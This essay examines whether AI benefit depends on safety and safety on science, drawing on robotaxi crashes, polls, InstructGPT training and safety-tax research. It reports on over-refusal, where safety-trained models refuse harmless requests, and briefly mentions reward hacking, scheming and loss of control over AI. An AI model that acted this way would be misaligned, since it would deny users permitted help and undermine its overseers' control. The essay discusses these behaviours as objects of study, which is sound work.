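# AI Safety, AI Benefit and the Role of Science in Safety

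## What "safe", "beneficial" and "science-led" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that usually require human intelligence, such as writing text or recognising a face in a photograph. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from such software, whether from accidents, misuse or people losing control of the system. For years it was the concern of a small group of philosophers and computer scientists. Governments took it up in late 2023, when Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and Britain and the United States announced public AI safety institutes.

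The American institute sat inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, and in May 2024 the government released a strategy for it. In the announcement, NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, the strategy rests on two principles: "beneficial AI depends on AI safety", and "AI safety depends on science". Both ideas recur in debates about AI, usually as if their meaning were obvious. Put a little more exactly:

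- Claim A: how much people benefit from AI depends on how safe AI is.
- Claim B: how safe AI is depends on scientific measurement of its dangers.

Whether either claim is true turns on what its words mean, including the innocent-looking "depends on".

### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. "General-purpose" means the same model can draft a complaint to a landlord, repair a spreadsheet formula and explain a blood test. A spam filter is not a frontier model, however well it works, because it does only one job.

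Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Suppose someone asks an assistant to tidy an overfull inbox, and it deletes every message. This is a failure of alignment, because the assistant had the skill to do the job but produced a result its user never wanted. An aligned system can still be dangerous. For example, a system that writes a scam email for a fraudster is doing what its user intends. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit, notes that the relevant intentions may be those of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. Whether a system counts as aligned therefore depends on whose intentions are used as the standard.

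"Safety" can refer to a kind of work, some of it mundane, such as when a bank's staff try to trick their own payments assistant with forged invoices before customers use it. It can also refer to the property that this work is supposed to produce, which Bengio and colleagues define as being "unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits the word to unintended harm in settings without an attacker, which would exclude the forged invoices. The wider usage is common in international policy documents, and it is more useful for claim A because a customer whose account is emptied loses the same money whether the cause was an attacker or a malfunction.

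An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, or tends to do. A tax office runs one when its staff pose as confused taxpayers, put awkward questions to a new chatbot and grade the replies. The replies can show both capability, such as whether the chatbot can explain a deduction, and tendency, such as whether it invents a deduction when the law offers none. A high score on capability does not establish how the chatbot tends to behave. A benchmark is a fixed, reusable set of test items with a scoring rule, like a driving-theory paper that is the same for every candidate and marked from the same key. Benchmarks allow comparison between models, but they measure only what their items cover.

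AI benefit means the gains in welfare that people actually receive from AI, not what the systems could do in principle. For example, a deaf man benefits when live captions on his phone let him follow the conversation at a family dinner.

### A diagnostic model that no clinic uses

An AI system's benefit includes only the good that people actually receive from it. For example, tests might show that a model finds early tumours in chest scans as reliably as a good radiologist. The model still has no benefit if clinics don't use it, because no patient gets an earlier diagnosis. Clinics might not use it because the hospital's records software cannot send it the images, the insurer will not pay for the reading, and nobody has settled who is responsible for a missed tumour.

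Of those obstacles, only the question of who is responsible for mistakes has much to do with safety. Even a flawless version of the model would go unused until somebody fixed the software and the billing. So even if claim A is true, it cannot mean that safety is enough for benefit.

The gap between capability and use in this hypothetical example also exists in practice. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. Differences that large are hard to explain by what models can do in a laboratory. Bengio and colleagues also conclude that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. Use does not guarantee benefit either, because a person can consult a chatbot every day and be worse off for its advice.

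### Three meanings of "depends on"

"Depends on" can express necessity, likelihood or composition. A plant depends on water because it cannot live without it. A harvest depends on the weather because good weather makes a good harvest more likely, though some farmers do well in a bad year. The strength of a football team depends on its goalkeeper because the goalkeeper is part of the team. People move between these senses without noticing. Bengio and colleagues write that for AI to realise its full potential, "risks must be effectively managed", which sounds like necessity. But the reason they give, that misuse, malfunctions and disruption "can erode trust and impede adoption", is about likelihood.

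Each reading requires different evidence. If claim A means that there can be no benefit without safety, a single clear case of people benefiting from an unsafe technology refutes it. Such cases are easy to find. For example, people drove to work for decades before seat belts became standard. A defender could make a narrower claim, such as that no benefit survives a large enough disaster. That is hard to deny if the disaster is human extinction, but it has little bearing on whether a clinic should buy a scan reader this year.

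As a statement of likelihood, claim A survives any number of counterexamples. It amounts to this:

expected benefit if developers make a system safer > expected benefit if they do not, all else equal.

To test this claim, researchers could give similar hospitals either a safer or a less safe version of the same model, then compare how many doctors use each and how their patients fare. A correlation between safety and popularity across products would prove little, because a well-run company may make products that are both safe and popular without either quality causing the other. The safer version can also be less beneficial. For example, a safeguard that makes the scan reader withhold half its findings could leave patients worse off.

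The composition reading depends first on an argument about what to count, not on an experiment. If benefit means gains minus harms, then preventing a harm raises benefit by arithmetic, and safety is part of benefit. If benefit means gains alone, with harms counted separately, the reading fails. Even on the net definition, it implies less than its supporters may hope. A safeguard that prevents harm worth *h* and gives up gains worth *c* raises net benefit only if *h* is greater than *c*, and finding those two values takes empirical work. A net total can also hide who is harmed, since one person's gain may offset another person's injury.

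Claim B can also be read as a claim about necessity or about likelihood. The necessity reading fails in easy cases. A hospital that keeps its scan-reading AI disconnected from any machine that can issue prescriptions has ruled out one kind of harm without measuring anything. The necessity reading is more plausible for systems that people want to give wide powers, because restricting their access would defeat their purpose. Testing the likelihood reading would mean comparing harm rates between carefully measured systems and the rest. That comparison mostly can't be made yet because, as Bengio and colleagues note, systematic data on how common and severe AI harms are remain limited for most risks.

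The two senses of "safety" differ in whether measurement is part of them. A bridge can be sound before any engineer inspects it, so being safe does not consist of measurement. But measurement is part of safety *work*, and part of any justified assurance that the bridge will hold. Claim B is therefore strongest as a claim about knowing that a system is safe. This version is still substantial, because regulators and hospitals act on what they can know.

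A measurement is scientific only if other people can repeat it and its result could go against the tester's hopes. A developer's impression that a model seems well behaved is an observation, but not a scientific test. In 2024, NIST listed a lack of standardised metrics for frontier AI and underdeveloped methods of testing and validation among the problems its institute would have to tackle. A decision about AI is "science-led" if it follows from the results of scientific tests, so the assurance the term gives depends on how good those tests are.

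### How wide is "safety"?

The largest disagreement is about which harms count as safety problems. In the narrow sense, AI safety concerns catastrophe, above all a loss of human control over very capable systems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces this view to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom reasoned that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could turn out so well or so badly that research on alignment has to come first. Yudkowsky argues that any superintelligence built with current methods will escape control and cause human extinction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned such worries into technical problems, including reward hacking, where a system collects its reward through a trick instead of doing the task.

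The case for the narrow reading rests mostly on the stakes. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a critique of the field, quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. When an interviewer raised present dangers such as biometric surveillance, Tegmark replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true, but setting priorities also requires an estimate of how likely extinction is and how much a given piece of research would reduce that likelihood.

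On the broad reading, safety also covers bias, invasions of privacy, concentrated power and other social harms. Lazar and Nelson's *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023, was an early and influential argument for this reading. They observed that big AI companies were reportedly investing in the young field of AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They judged the field's technical agenda inadequate and called for a "sociotechnical" one. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means considering the risks of a technical system in the context of the larger social systems around it. For example, the same model for screening job applications is more dangerous at a firm that hears no appeals than at one where a person reviews every rejection.

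In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for a broad definition, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They compare this with two rival definitions, one that limits the field to future catastrophe and one that treats it as a branch of safety engineering. They judge each definition by whether it explains why the field's recognised projects belong together and whether adopting it would help to reduce harm.

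They argue that the catastrophic definition does badly on the explanatory question because most technical safety work applies to harms of any size. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, because both were in the text it learned from. The engineering definition excludes philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reason to seek power, which nearly everyone counts as AI safety. Any narrower definition also makes it harder to reduce harm, because it gives some useful projects and some knowledgeable people low priority before anyone has assessed their merits. It also lets a company talk about distant catastrophe while resisting rules on what it sells today.

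Research on catastrophe could lose out under the broad definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still win on merit if it prevents more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect that it will not. This is fair in principle, but it assumes that funders can judge merit equally well across all kinds of harm. They also note that technical work is much easier to do and to assess on systems that already exist. Funders who rely on demonstrated merit could therefore favour work on harms that have already occurred over work on unprecedented catastrophes.

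Silva used language models to sort 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total and overtook AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies discrimination, privacy and accountability. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, against 78% of ethics papers. Silva's definitions exaggerate this contrast, because safety was deliberately defined narrowly, so that most work on social bias counted as ethics, and a mention of catastrophic risk alone did not count as harm to people. Still, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) describes a similar split in vocabulary, with the ethics papers centring on bias and fairness and words for catastrophic risk appearing only in the safety papers.

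A more surprising finding in the same data supports the philosophers' case. Only 28 of the safety papers (1.3%) were about keeping control of AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Nearly three quarters were about how models work inside, how to attack them or how to train them to behave better, and this research is useful against both large and small harms. Conference papers are an imperfect sample because much of the field grew up outside universities, but researchers who publish under the narrow label evidently do a lot of general-purpose work.

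Other critics doubt that "safety" is the right word even for the harms it could cover. In *AI Safety*, Deepak P. (2024) distinguishes several things the word might mean: that software works as expected, that it withstands hackers, and that it does nothing visibly undesirable. Deepak P. then describes a woman whose job application an AI system rejects for reasons that correlate with her sex or race. The software has no bug and nobody has hacked it. If it gives no reasons, she cannot show that it wronged her. Deepak P. fears that such a system could pass as "safe AI", and that the label would give it a "veneer".

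Under the definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose, the rejected applicant's case is plainly a safety matter, so the complaint is an objection to the narrow usage of "safety" more than to the word itself. The complaint still poses a problem for claim B, because nobody measures a harm that nobody can see. A safety programme that waits for measurements will miss such a harm unless someone first forces disclosure of the system's decisions.

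A broad definition of "safety" still needs a limit. If it covered everything good about a technology, claim A, that benefit depends on safety, would be true by definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude from the field questions about who may legitimately hold power, justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and work on helping people flourish. The phrase "serious harm" sets a limit by severity rather than by kind, so one unfair job rejection may not count, but the same rejection repeated across a whole labour market would.

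Official usage has become narrower. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) focuses on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered, but keeps effects on jobs and human autonomy. The U.S. government has dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISSI calls the commercial products it helps to test "SI systems", and its evaluations of national security threats focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

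The word "demonstrable" sets a requirement for evidence, which raises what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench poor measures, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed. People who have to decide anyway tend to take one of three approaches. Those who take a precautionary approach don't delay protection just because harm is unproven. Under a commercial approach, companies release products and rely on customers, competitors and the courts to expose and correct flaws. Those who take an evidence-led approach base each decision on test results, and tighten or loosen the rules as the results come in.

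## Whether AI's benefits depend on its safety

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly named Open Philanthropy, pays for work that speeds up science and also for work that guards against AI and biological catastrophes. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, explain why the funder thinks these aims belong together. Their essay is a clear defence of claim A, that how much people benefit from AI depends on how safe it is. It contains three arguments, and each could fail while the others stand:

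- Catastrophe: a large enough disaster would end AI's benefits or set them back.
- Trust: accidents turn the public against a technology, and people get nothing from a technology they reject.
- Usefulness: a safer technology often does its job better.

Berger and Oehlsen also count safety as a form of progress in itself, since a safer life is a better one. This is the composition reading of claim A, and it doesn't show that preventing a harm brings any gain beyond the safety itself.

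### Catastrophe

Written out, the catastrophe argument has three premises:

1. AI could cause or enable a disaster that destroys much of what people would otherwise gain from it.
2. Work done in advance can make such a disaster less likely.
3. That work gives up less benefit than it saves.

If all three are true, safety work raises the expected benefit of AI. The disasters Berger and Oehlsen have in mind are engineered pandemics and a loss of human control over AI. Suppose such a disaster has probability *p* and would wipe out all of AI's future benefit, *B*. The expected benefit is then (1 − *p*)*B*. If safety work cuts *p* from 5% to 4%, the expected benefit rises from 0.95*B* to 0.96*B*. A gain of 1% of *B* would justify a great deal of spending, but these percentages are invented, and the real ones are very hard to estimate.

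Even the funder's staff disagree about how large the risks are. Matt Clancy, a colleague of Berger and Oehlsen, compared the health and income gains from science with the harms that participants in a forecasting tournament expected from new technology. When he excluded rare, extreme disasters, the gains far outweighed the harms. But the catastrophe argument is entirely about those disasters, and the funder's biosecurity team thinks the forecasts badly underestimate biological risk.

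The Effective Altruism Forum post *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* describes a similar split between people who worry about human extinction and members of the "progress studies" movement, who want faster technological and economic growth. It compares humanity to the passengers of a car on a highway. Both groups think the trip is good and that going faster would be better as long as the car doesn't crash. The first group thinks the car is out of control and shouldn't accelerate until the steering improves. The second thinks the car is already slowing down and that better steering is worth having but secondary. Both can therefore accept the form of the argument, but they disagree about how likely a crash is and how much speed is worth giving up to avoid one.

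Maria Ressa, co-chair of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, made a more sweeping version of the claim in a United Nations (2026) press release, saying that on the present trajectory "humanity will fail to realize the gains it promises". Taken literally, this is too strong, because people are already realising some of the gains. The panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) mentions radiologists who use AI to detect breast cancer earlier. The catastrophe argument is about the total benefit over the long run, not the gains of any one year.

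### Accidents and public trust

The trust argument holds that unsafe technologies have accidents, and that accidents make people distrust the whole technology, including the products of companies that did nothing wrong. People who distrust it then refuse to use it or press governments to stop it, and so lose its benefits. The argument fails if any of these steps is false.

Berger and Oehlsen's main example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which they attribute partly to a lack of operational safety measures. They write that the public backlash kept new nuclear plants from coming online for 30 years. This is an overstatement, because American utilities kept opening reactors that were already under construction, and the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee started its first reactor in 1996.

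New orders had already nearly stopped when the accident happened. American utilities ordered about forty reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than planners had expected and construction costs were climbing. The accident may have prevented a recovery, and the stricter rules that followed made half-built plants more expensive, but the American record alone doesn't show how much of the long period without new orders was due to fear. Fukushima in 2011 provides clearer evidence of fear's effect, because Germany began shutting down working reactors within days of an accident on the other side of the world.

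Self-driving cars allow a closer comparison, because two companies were running driverless taxis in San Francisco when one of them had a notorious accident. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect her underneath, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. This account comes from *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California.

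Cruise left the dragging out of its written report to the federal road safety regulator. It gave the regulator a video showing the dragging, but did not correct the written account in a further report ten days after the crash. According to The Drive's *California Suspends Cruise Robotaxi Operations Over Risk to Public Safety*, state investigators at first received only part of the footage and learned from another agency that the car had moved again. On 24 October California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites, among other grounds, that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

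In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's taxis. It had put more than $10 billion into the company since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). In its announcement, GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market", but did not mention the accident. GM had obvious reasons to prefer that explanation, but the market was competitive, since Cruise's main rival was growing fast.

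That rival was Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, a period that includes the Cruise accident and its aftermath. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1.53 million rides in California alone in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. Ridership dipped over the summer, but this coincided with a pause in Waymo's freeway service.

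So the Cruise accident does not seem to have spoiled the market for driverless taxis, and there is little sign that it made the public more afraid. The motoring association AAA regularly surveys Americans about self-driving vehicles. Fronteras Desk's *Survey* (2024) reports that 55% were afraid of them in 2022, 68% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. AAA ran the 2023 survey early that year, months before the accident, so the jump in fear came before it. By the 2025 survey, the share had fallen to about six in ten, according to Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*.

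Waymo could grow despite public fear of driverless cars because it needed only a small number of willing passengers in a few cities. In February 2026, 5% of American adults said they had ever ridden in a driverless car (Pew Research Center, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, 2026). Batur and Pendyala put the figure at roughly 7%, using a survey of 8,567 adults from February and March. Fear might slow growth later, when the company needs less adventurous customers or seeks permission to operate in places where most voters oppose it.

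Waymo has a good safety record, but that doesn't establish that it prospered because it was safer than Cruise. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Robotaxi companies must report scrapes that an ordinary driver would ignore, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. To make the reports comparable, the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22% of the 736 on their list. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The overall figure ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

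Waymo reported in September 2026 that, over more than 270 million miles up to the end of June, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. A company's account of its own safety deserves some suspicion, but the figure for injuries is almost the same as the insurers' figure for a smaller, earlier sample.

Nobody can make the same calculation for Cruise, because the company did not publish how many miles its cars had driven. The IIHS researchers could only count its crashes, and they found 50 serious enough to report to the police. The comparison therefore can't show that the safer company won, but it does show how quickly an accident can end a service when a regulator loses confidence in the operator. Cruise lost its driverless permits 22 days after the crash, and its passengers lost whatever benefit they had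 been getting. The regulator's distrust mattered most because the regulator could take the cars off the road, and Cruise's incomplete account of the crash was part of the reason for that distrust.

### A billion uneasy users

The trust argument is harder to make for chatbots. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults, conducted in late September 2026 by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (margin of error 2.9 percentage points). Meanwhile, the UN panel reports that over a billion people around the world use conversational AI every week. That total is approximate because companies don't publish figures that can be added up reliably, but OpenAI alone reports nearly a billion weekly ChatGPT users, so the scale is probably right.

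These findings are compatible. One is about Americans and the other is about the world, and a person can also think that an industry is moving too fast and still like its products. Still, if general unease kept most people away from AI, it would be hard to explain why so many have started using it so quickly.

Unease could be slowing adoption without stopping it, since even more people might use chatbots if they trusted them. Opinion polls and user counts can't show whether this is happening. A better test would be to give credible evidence of a tool's safety to a random half of its potential users, then count how many people in each half are using it some months later.

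Distrust might matter more where mistakes do more harm. The AP-NORC poll gives this weak support. Only 21% of adults had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or issue in the coming election, and only 10% to decide whom to vote for, but these low numbers may have little to do with trust because many people feel no need for help with their vote. Health questions are evidence against it. According to the United Nations panel, one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness, so people are taking serious questions to general-purpose systems whose factual errors could hurt them.

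A more plausible dividing line is who decides whether to use the AI. Someone with a worrying rash can open an app in private and accept the risk. A hospital or transport regulator has to answer for harm to other people, so it has reason to demand evidence of safety before approving a system. The panel notes that diagnostic AI built for a single task fits within existing medical regulation, which gives hospitals an established way to ask for that evidence. If this is right, the trust argument is strongest for uses that need an institution's permission and weak for products that people can download themselves. The Cruise and chatbot cases fit this pattern, but two cases are weak evidence for a general rule.

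Adoption can also be low for reasons unrelated to distrust. According to the panel, about a third of teachers reported using AI as of 2024, and non-users most often named a lack of knowledge and skills as a barrier. Safer chatbots would do little for teachers who don't know how to use the current ones.

### Safer tools that work better

The usefulness argument assumes that some features that prevent harm also make a product better at its job. It doesn't depend on what the public thinks. Berger and Oehlsen's central example is again the self-driving car, whose main purpose is to get people to their destination without hitting anything. An engineer who improves the car's ability to notice pedestrians makes it both safer and more useful.

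Not every safeguard works like this. If a chatbot refuses to help someone make a weapon, this protects the public but does nothing for a user who wants a recipe for lentil soup. The usefulness argument is strong when the harm is a failure at the task itself. It is weaker when the harm comes from misuse or falls on outsiders, since the user may then get nothing in return for the safeguard. (Training a model to be safe can also change how well it does unrelated work, which is a separate question.)

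Education provides some experimental evidence. The UN panel describes a randomised trial in Türkiye in which nearly a thousand secondary school students practised mathematics with a standard chatbot, with a safeguarded tutor that gave hints and led them through the reasoning, or with no AI. During practice, students with the standard chatbot did 48% better than those without AI, and students with the safeguarded tutor did 127% better. In a later assessment, the students who had relied on the standard chatbot underperformed. The safeguarded tutor reduced this damage.

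The safeguard in this trial made the tool more useful during practice and less harmful afterwards, as the usefulness argument predicts. But the panel doesn't report that students who used the safeguarded tutor learned more than students who had no AI. The safeguard was also a teaching design, so the result may not apply to protections that refuse or restrict requests.

The trial also shows a weakness in the last step of the trust argument, which assumes that people benefit from what they adopt. A student using the standard chatbot would have had good reason to be pleased with it, since the practice problems were going well. If users can't see the harm a product does, it can become popular even though it is bad for them. Making it safer would then increase the benefit even if it attracted no new users.

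Progress in capability can also make new safety methods possible. Berger and Oehlsen mention detecting new pathogens in waste water, which became feasible only after engineers had built machines that read billions of genetic fragments cheaply. Not all safety work can come first, because some of it needs tools that don't exist yet.

### When caution withholds benefits

Berger and Oehlsen concede that concern about safety "can plainly go too far". Their first example is nuclear energy, which they call one of the safest forms of energy and think governments now restrict too heavily. So they use the same industry to warn against both too little safety and too much caution. The two warnings are compatible, but together they complicate the trust argument. If nuclear power was already among the safest sources of energy, the public's estimate of the danger held it back, and better engineering might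 not have changed that estimate.

Berger and Oehlsen describe genetically modified crops as hugely beneficial and extremely well understood, but say that safety concerns with little basis can still generate resistance to them. This resistance began without a disaster like Three Mile Island. Berger and Oehlsen do not estimate the harvests or lives lost to it, so the example shows that caution can withhold benefits but not how large the loss has been. People may reject a safe technology or embrace a risky one, so making AI safer will increase trust only if people can tell that it has become safer.

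Good rules can also become outdated. Berger and Oehlsen cite the ethics boards that American institutions set up after serious abuses in research on human subjects. These boards have helped prevent further abuse, but they now often delay low-risk studies by months, including harmless social science research. Similarly, American lawmakers responded to air and water pollution with a 1970 law that requires environmental reviews, and opponents now use that law to delay clean energy projects in court. AI rules could become outdated in the same way, probably faster.

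Caution can also be too weak. Berger and Oehlsen think it plausibly was in 2017, when the United States lifted a ban on funding for experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous. The government restored the ban in May 2025. Market pressure can also weaken caution. Berger and Oehlsen point out that no company or country had a reason to give up ozone-destroying chemicals on its own.

The deepest tension Berger and Oehlsen describe is that a single discovery may bring both benefits and dangers. They quote the scientist Michael Nielsen, who observes that quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, and also to nuclear weapons. Nobody could have had the first two without the knowledge behind the third. If parts of AI are like this, some safety measures will unavoidably sacrifice benefits, and the only question is whether the added safety is worth the loss. Berger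 and Oehlsen say they have no uniform answer. In one case, they devoted about 20% of a portfolio of grants for improving science to work that should also reduce biological risks, which they judged enough to offset any danger the rest might add. That is a sensible rule of thumb for a funder, but it doesn't help a legislator who has to approve or forbid a single technology.

### What safety cannot supply

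A perfectly safe AI system can still leave people no better off. Diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, can lead to blindness if it isn't treated in time. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for the condition, and the UN panel credits this work with saving thousands of patients from preventable blindness. The panel says the screening worked because an existing care network made sure that patients who needed treatment got it. Without that network, many of those patients would have received an accurate warning from the same software but no treatment.

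The panel finds that, across health care, AI has produced measurable benefits where clinics could refer patients onward, had the staff to treat them, followed up afterwards and had reliable translation into local languages. It also finds that clinically validated tools can still fail where their makers ignored poverty or poor infrastructure.

The same was true of older technologies. Electricity reached factories decades before it produced clear gains in productivity, because owners first had to redesign their factories around electric motors. Computers also disappointed economists in the 1980s, until firms rebuilt their processes and retrained their workers. At the launch of the panel's report, the UN envoy for digital technologies, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that AI's benefits "land where institutions, skills and data already exist", and warned that elsewhere the same technology can widen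 inequality.

This limits how useful claim A is to a government with a fixed budget. Where an unsafe model is the main obstacle to benefit, as it might be for a hospital that can't trust a tool's diagnoses, spending on safety will also increase the benefit. But a health ministry that already has a safe and accurate screening model, and too few eye doctors to treat the people it identifies, would help more patients by training doctors.

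## How safety training changes a model's usefulness

The self-driving car is an easy case for the argument that safety makes a system more useful, because avoiding pedestrians is part of its job. Researchers can check whether this also holds for language models by comparing a model before and after safety training.

### How preference training works

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They feed it an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the internet, and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it is good at guessing what comes next. Being good at this doesn't make the model helpful. If someone asks it for a camping checklist, it may respond with another forum post asking for one, or with an insult, because forums contain both.

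Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI dealt with this in its GPT-3 model. They hired 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, for 33,000 prompts. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score.
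3. GPT-3 answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted GPT-3 to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The second step turns human opinion into a number. The usual formula says that if a reward model gives two answers the scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

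The method can make a model more helpful and less harmful at the same time because unhelpful and harmful answers have the same origin. The irrelevant forum post and the insult are both plausible internet text, and the contractors give both low ratings. The model often already has the knowledge to give a good answer, so the training mostly changes which of its possible answers it gives.

The resulting models, called InstructGPT, were much more useful. The contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the full-sized model the same way, the contractors preferred its answers to the original's 85% of the time.

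InstructGPT's gains in safety were less consistent than its gains in usefulness. On tasks such as summarising a document, it made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%), which made it both safer and more useful. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but only when the prompt asked it to be respectful, and it did no better on two tests of social bias. The famous comparison between the small InstructGPT model and the large GPT-3 model is therefore mainly evidence that following instructions is useful, and weaker evidence that preventing harm is.

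### The alignment tax

InstructGPT also got worse on several public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, a term that now covers any capability, money or time given up to make a system safer. They greatly reduced the losses, at little expense, by also training the model on some of its original text during the third step. The contractors liked the resulting answers just as much.

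That was four years ago, and the concern has since moved to reasoning models, which write out a chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Here the damage goes in both directions. Training a model to reason can weaken the safety training it has already had, and restoring the safety can then weaken the reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the loss precisely. If *J*(θ₀) is the model's reasoning performance before safety training and *J*(θ) its performance afterwards, the change is

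Δ = *J*(θ) − *J*(θ₀),

and the model has paid a safety tax whenever Δ is negative. A model that solved 60 problems out of 100 before the training and 53 after it would have paid a tax of seven points.

*Safety Tax* (2025) measured how much reasoning accuracy models lost when they received safety training after reasoning training. It compared two sets of safety examples. Average accuracy fell by 7.09% with SafeChain, whose examples include reasoning about whether a request is safe, and by 30.91% with DirectRefusal, whose examples simply refuse. DirectRefusal was better at restoring safety, so the safer models in this experiment were worse at reasoning. Two models trained with DirectRefusal each lost about 15 points on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions.

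Two sets of examples are too few to establish a fixed relationship between gains in safety and losses in reasoning ability, but they show that the size of the loss depends heavily on how developers teach safety. Models may not need to reason at length about safety, since *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which shorter reasoning gave the better trade-off.

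*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as something that safety training will "inevitably" impose. That word is too strong, because researchers keep finding ways to lower the tax. One method identifies the parameters that matter most for reasoning and freezes them during safety training. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), researchers steered a model towards refusing harmful requests, then trained it on the reasoning it produced instead of on examples from a larger model. In a test on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, this gave better safety than a standard reinforcement-learning method, with comparable reasoning. Frontier models can be thousands of times larger, so the result may not hold for them. Still, since better methods have lowered the tax, it looks more like an engineering problem than an unavoidable effect of safety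 training.

### Refusing too much

Safety training can also make a model less useful in a way that reasoning scores don't measure. The model can keep all its skill but refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. For example, it might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen program because the request contains the word "kill".

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied why language models could learn to refuse harmless requests. They trained 54 small reward models, some on judgements of helpfulness, some on judgements of harmlessness and some on both. They then tested whether each model gave the better of two answers a higher score. The harmlessness-only models chose correctly 98.67% of the time when the right response was to refuse, but only 5.76% of the time when the prompt merely sounded dangerous and the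 right response was to answer. Guessing would have scored 50%. A language model trained on such scores would learn to refuse many harmless requests.

A safety test with only dangerous prompts would rate these reward models as nearly perfect. This matters because Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that benchmark makers often treat refusal rates and similar metrics as if they measured real harm.

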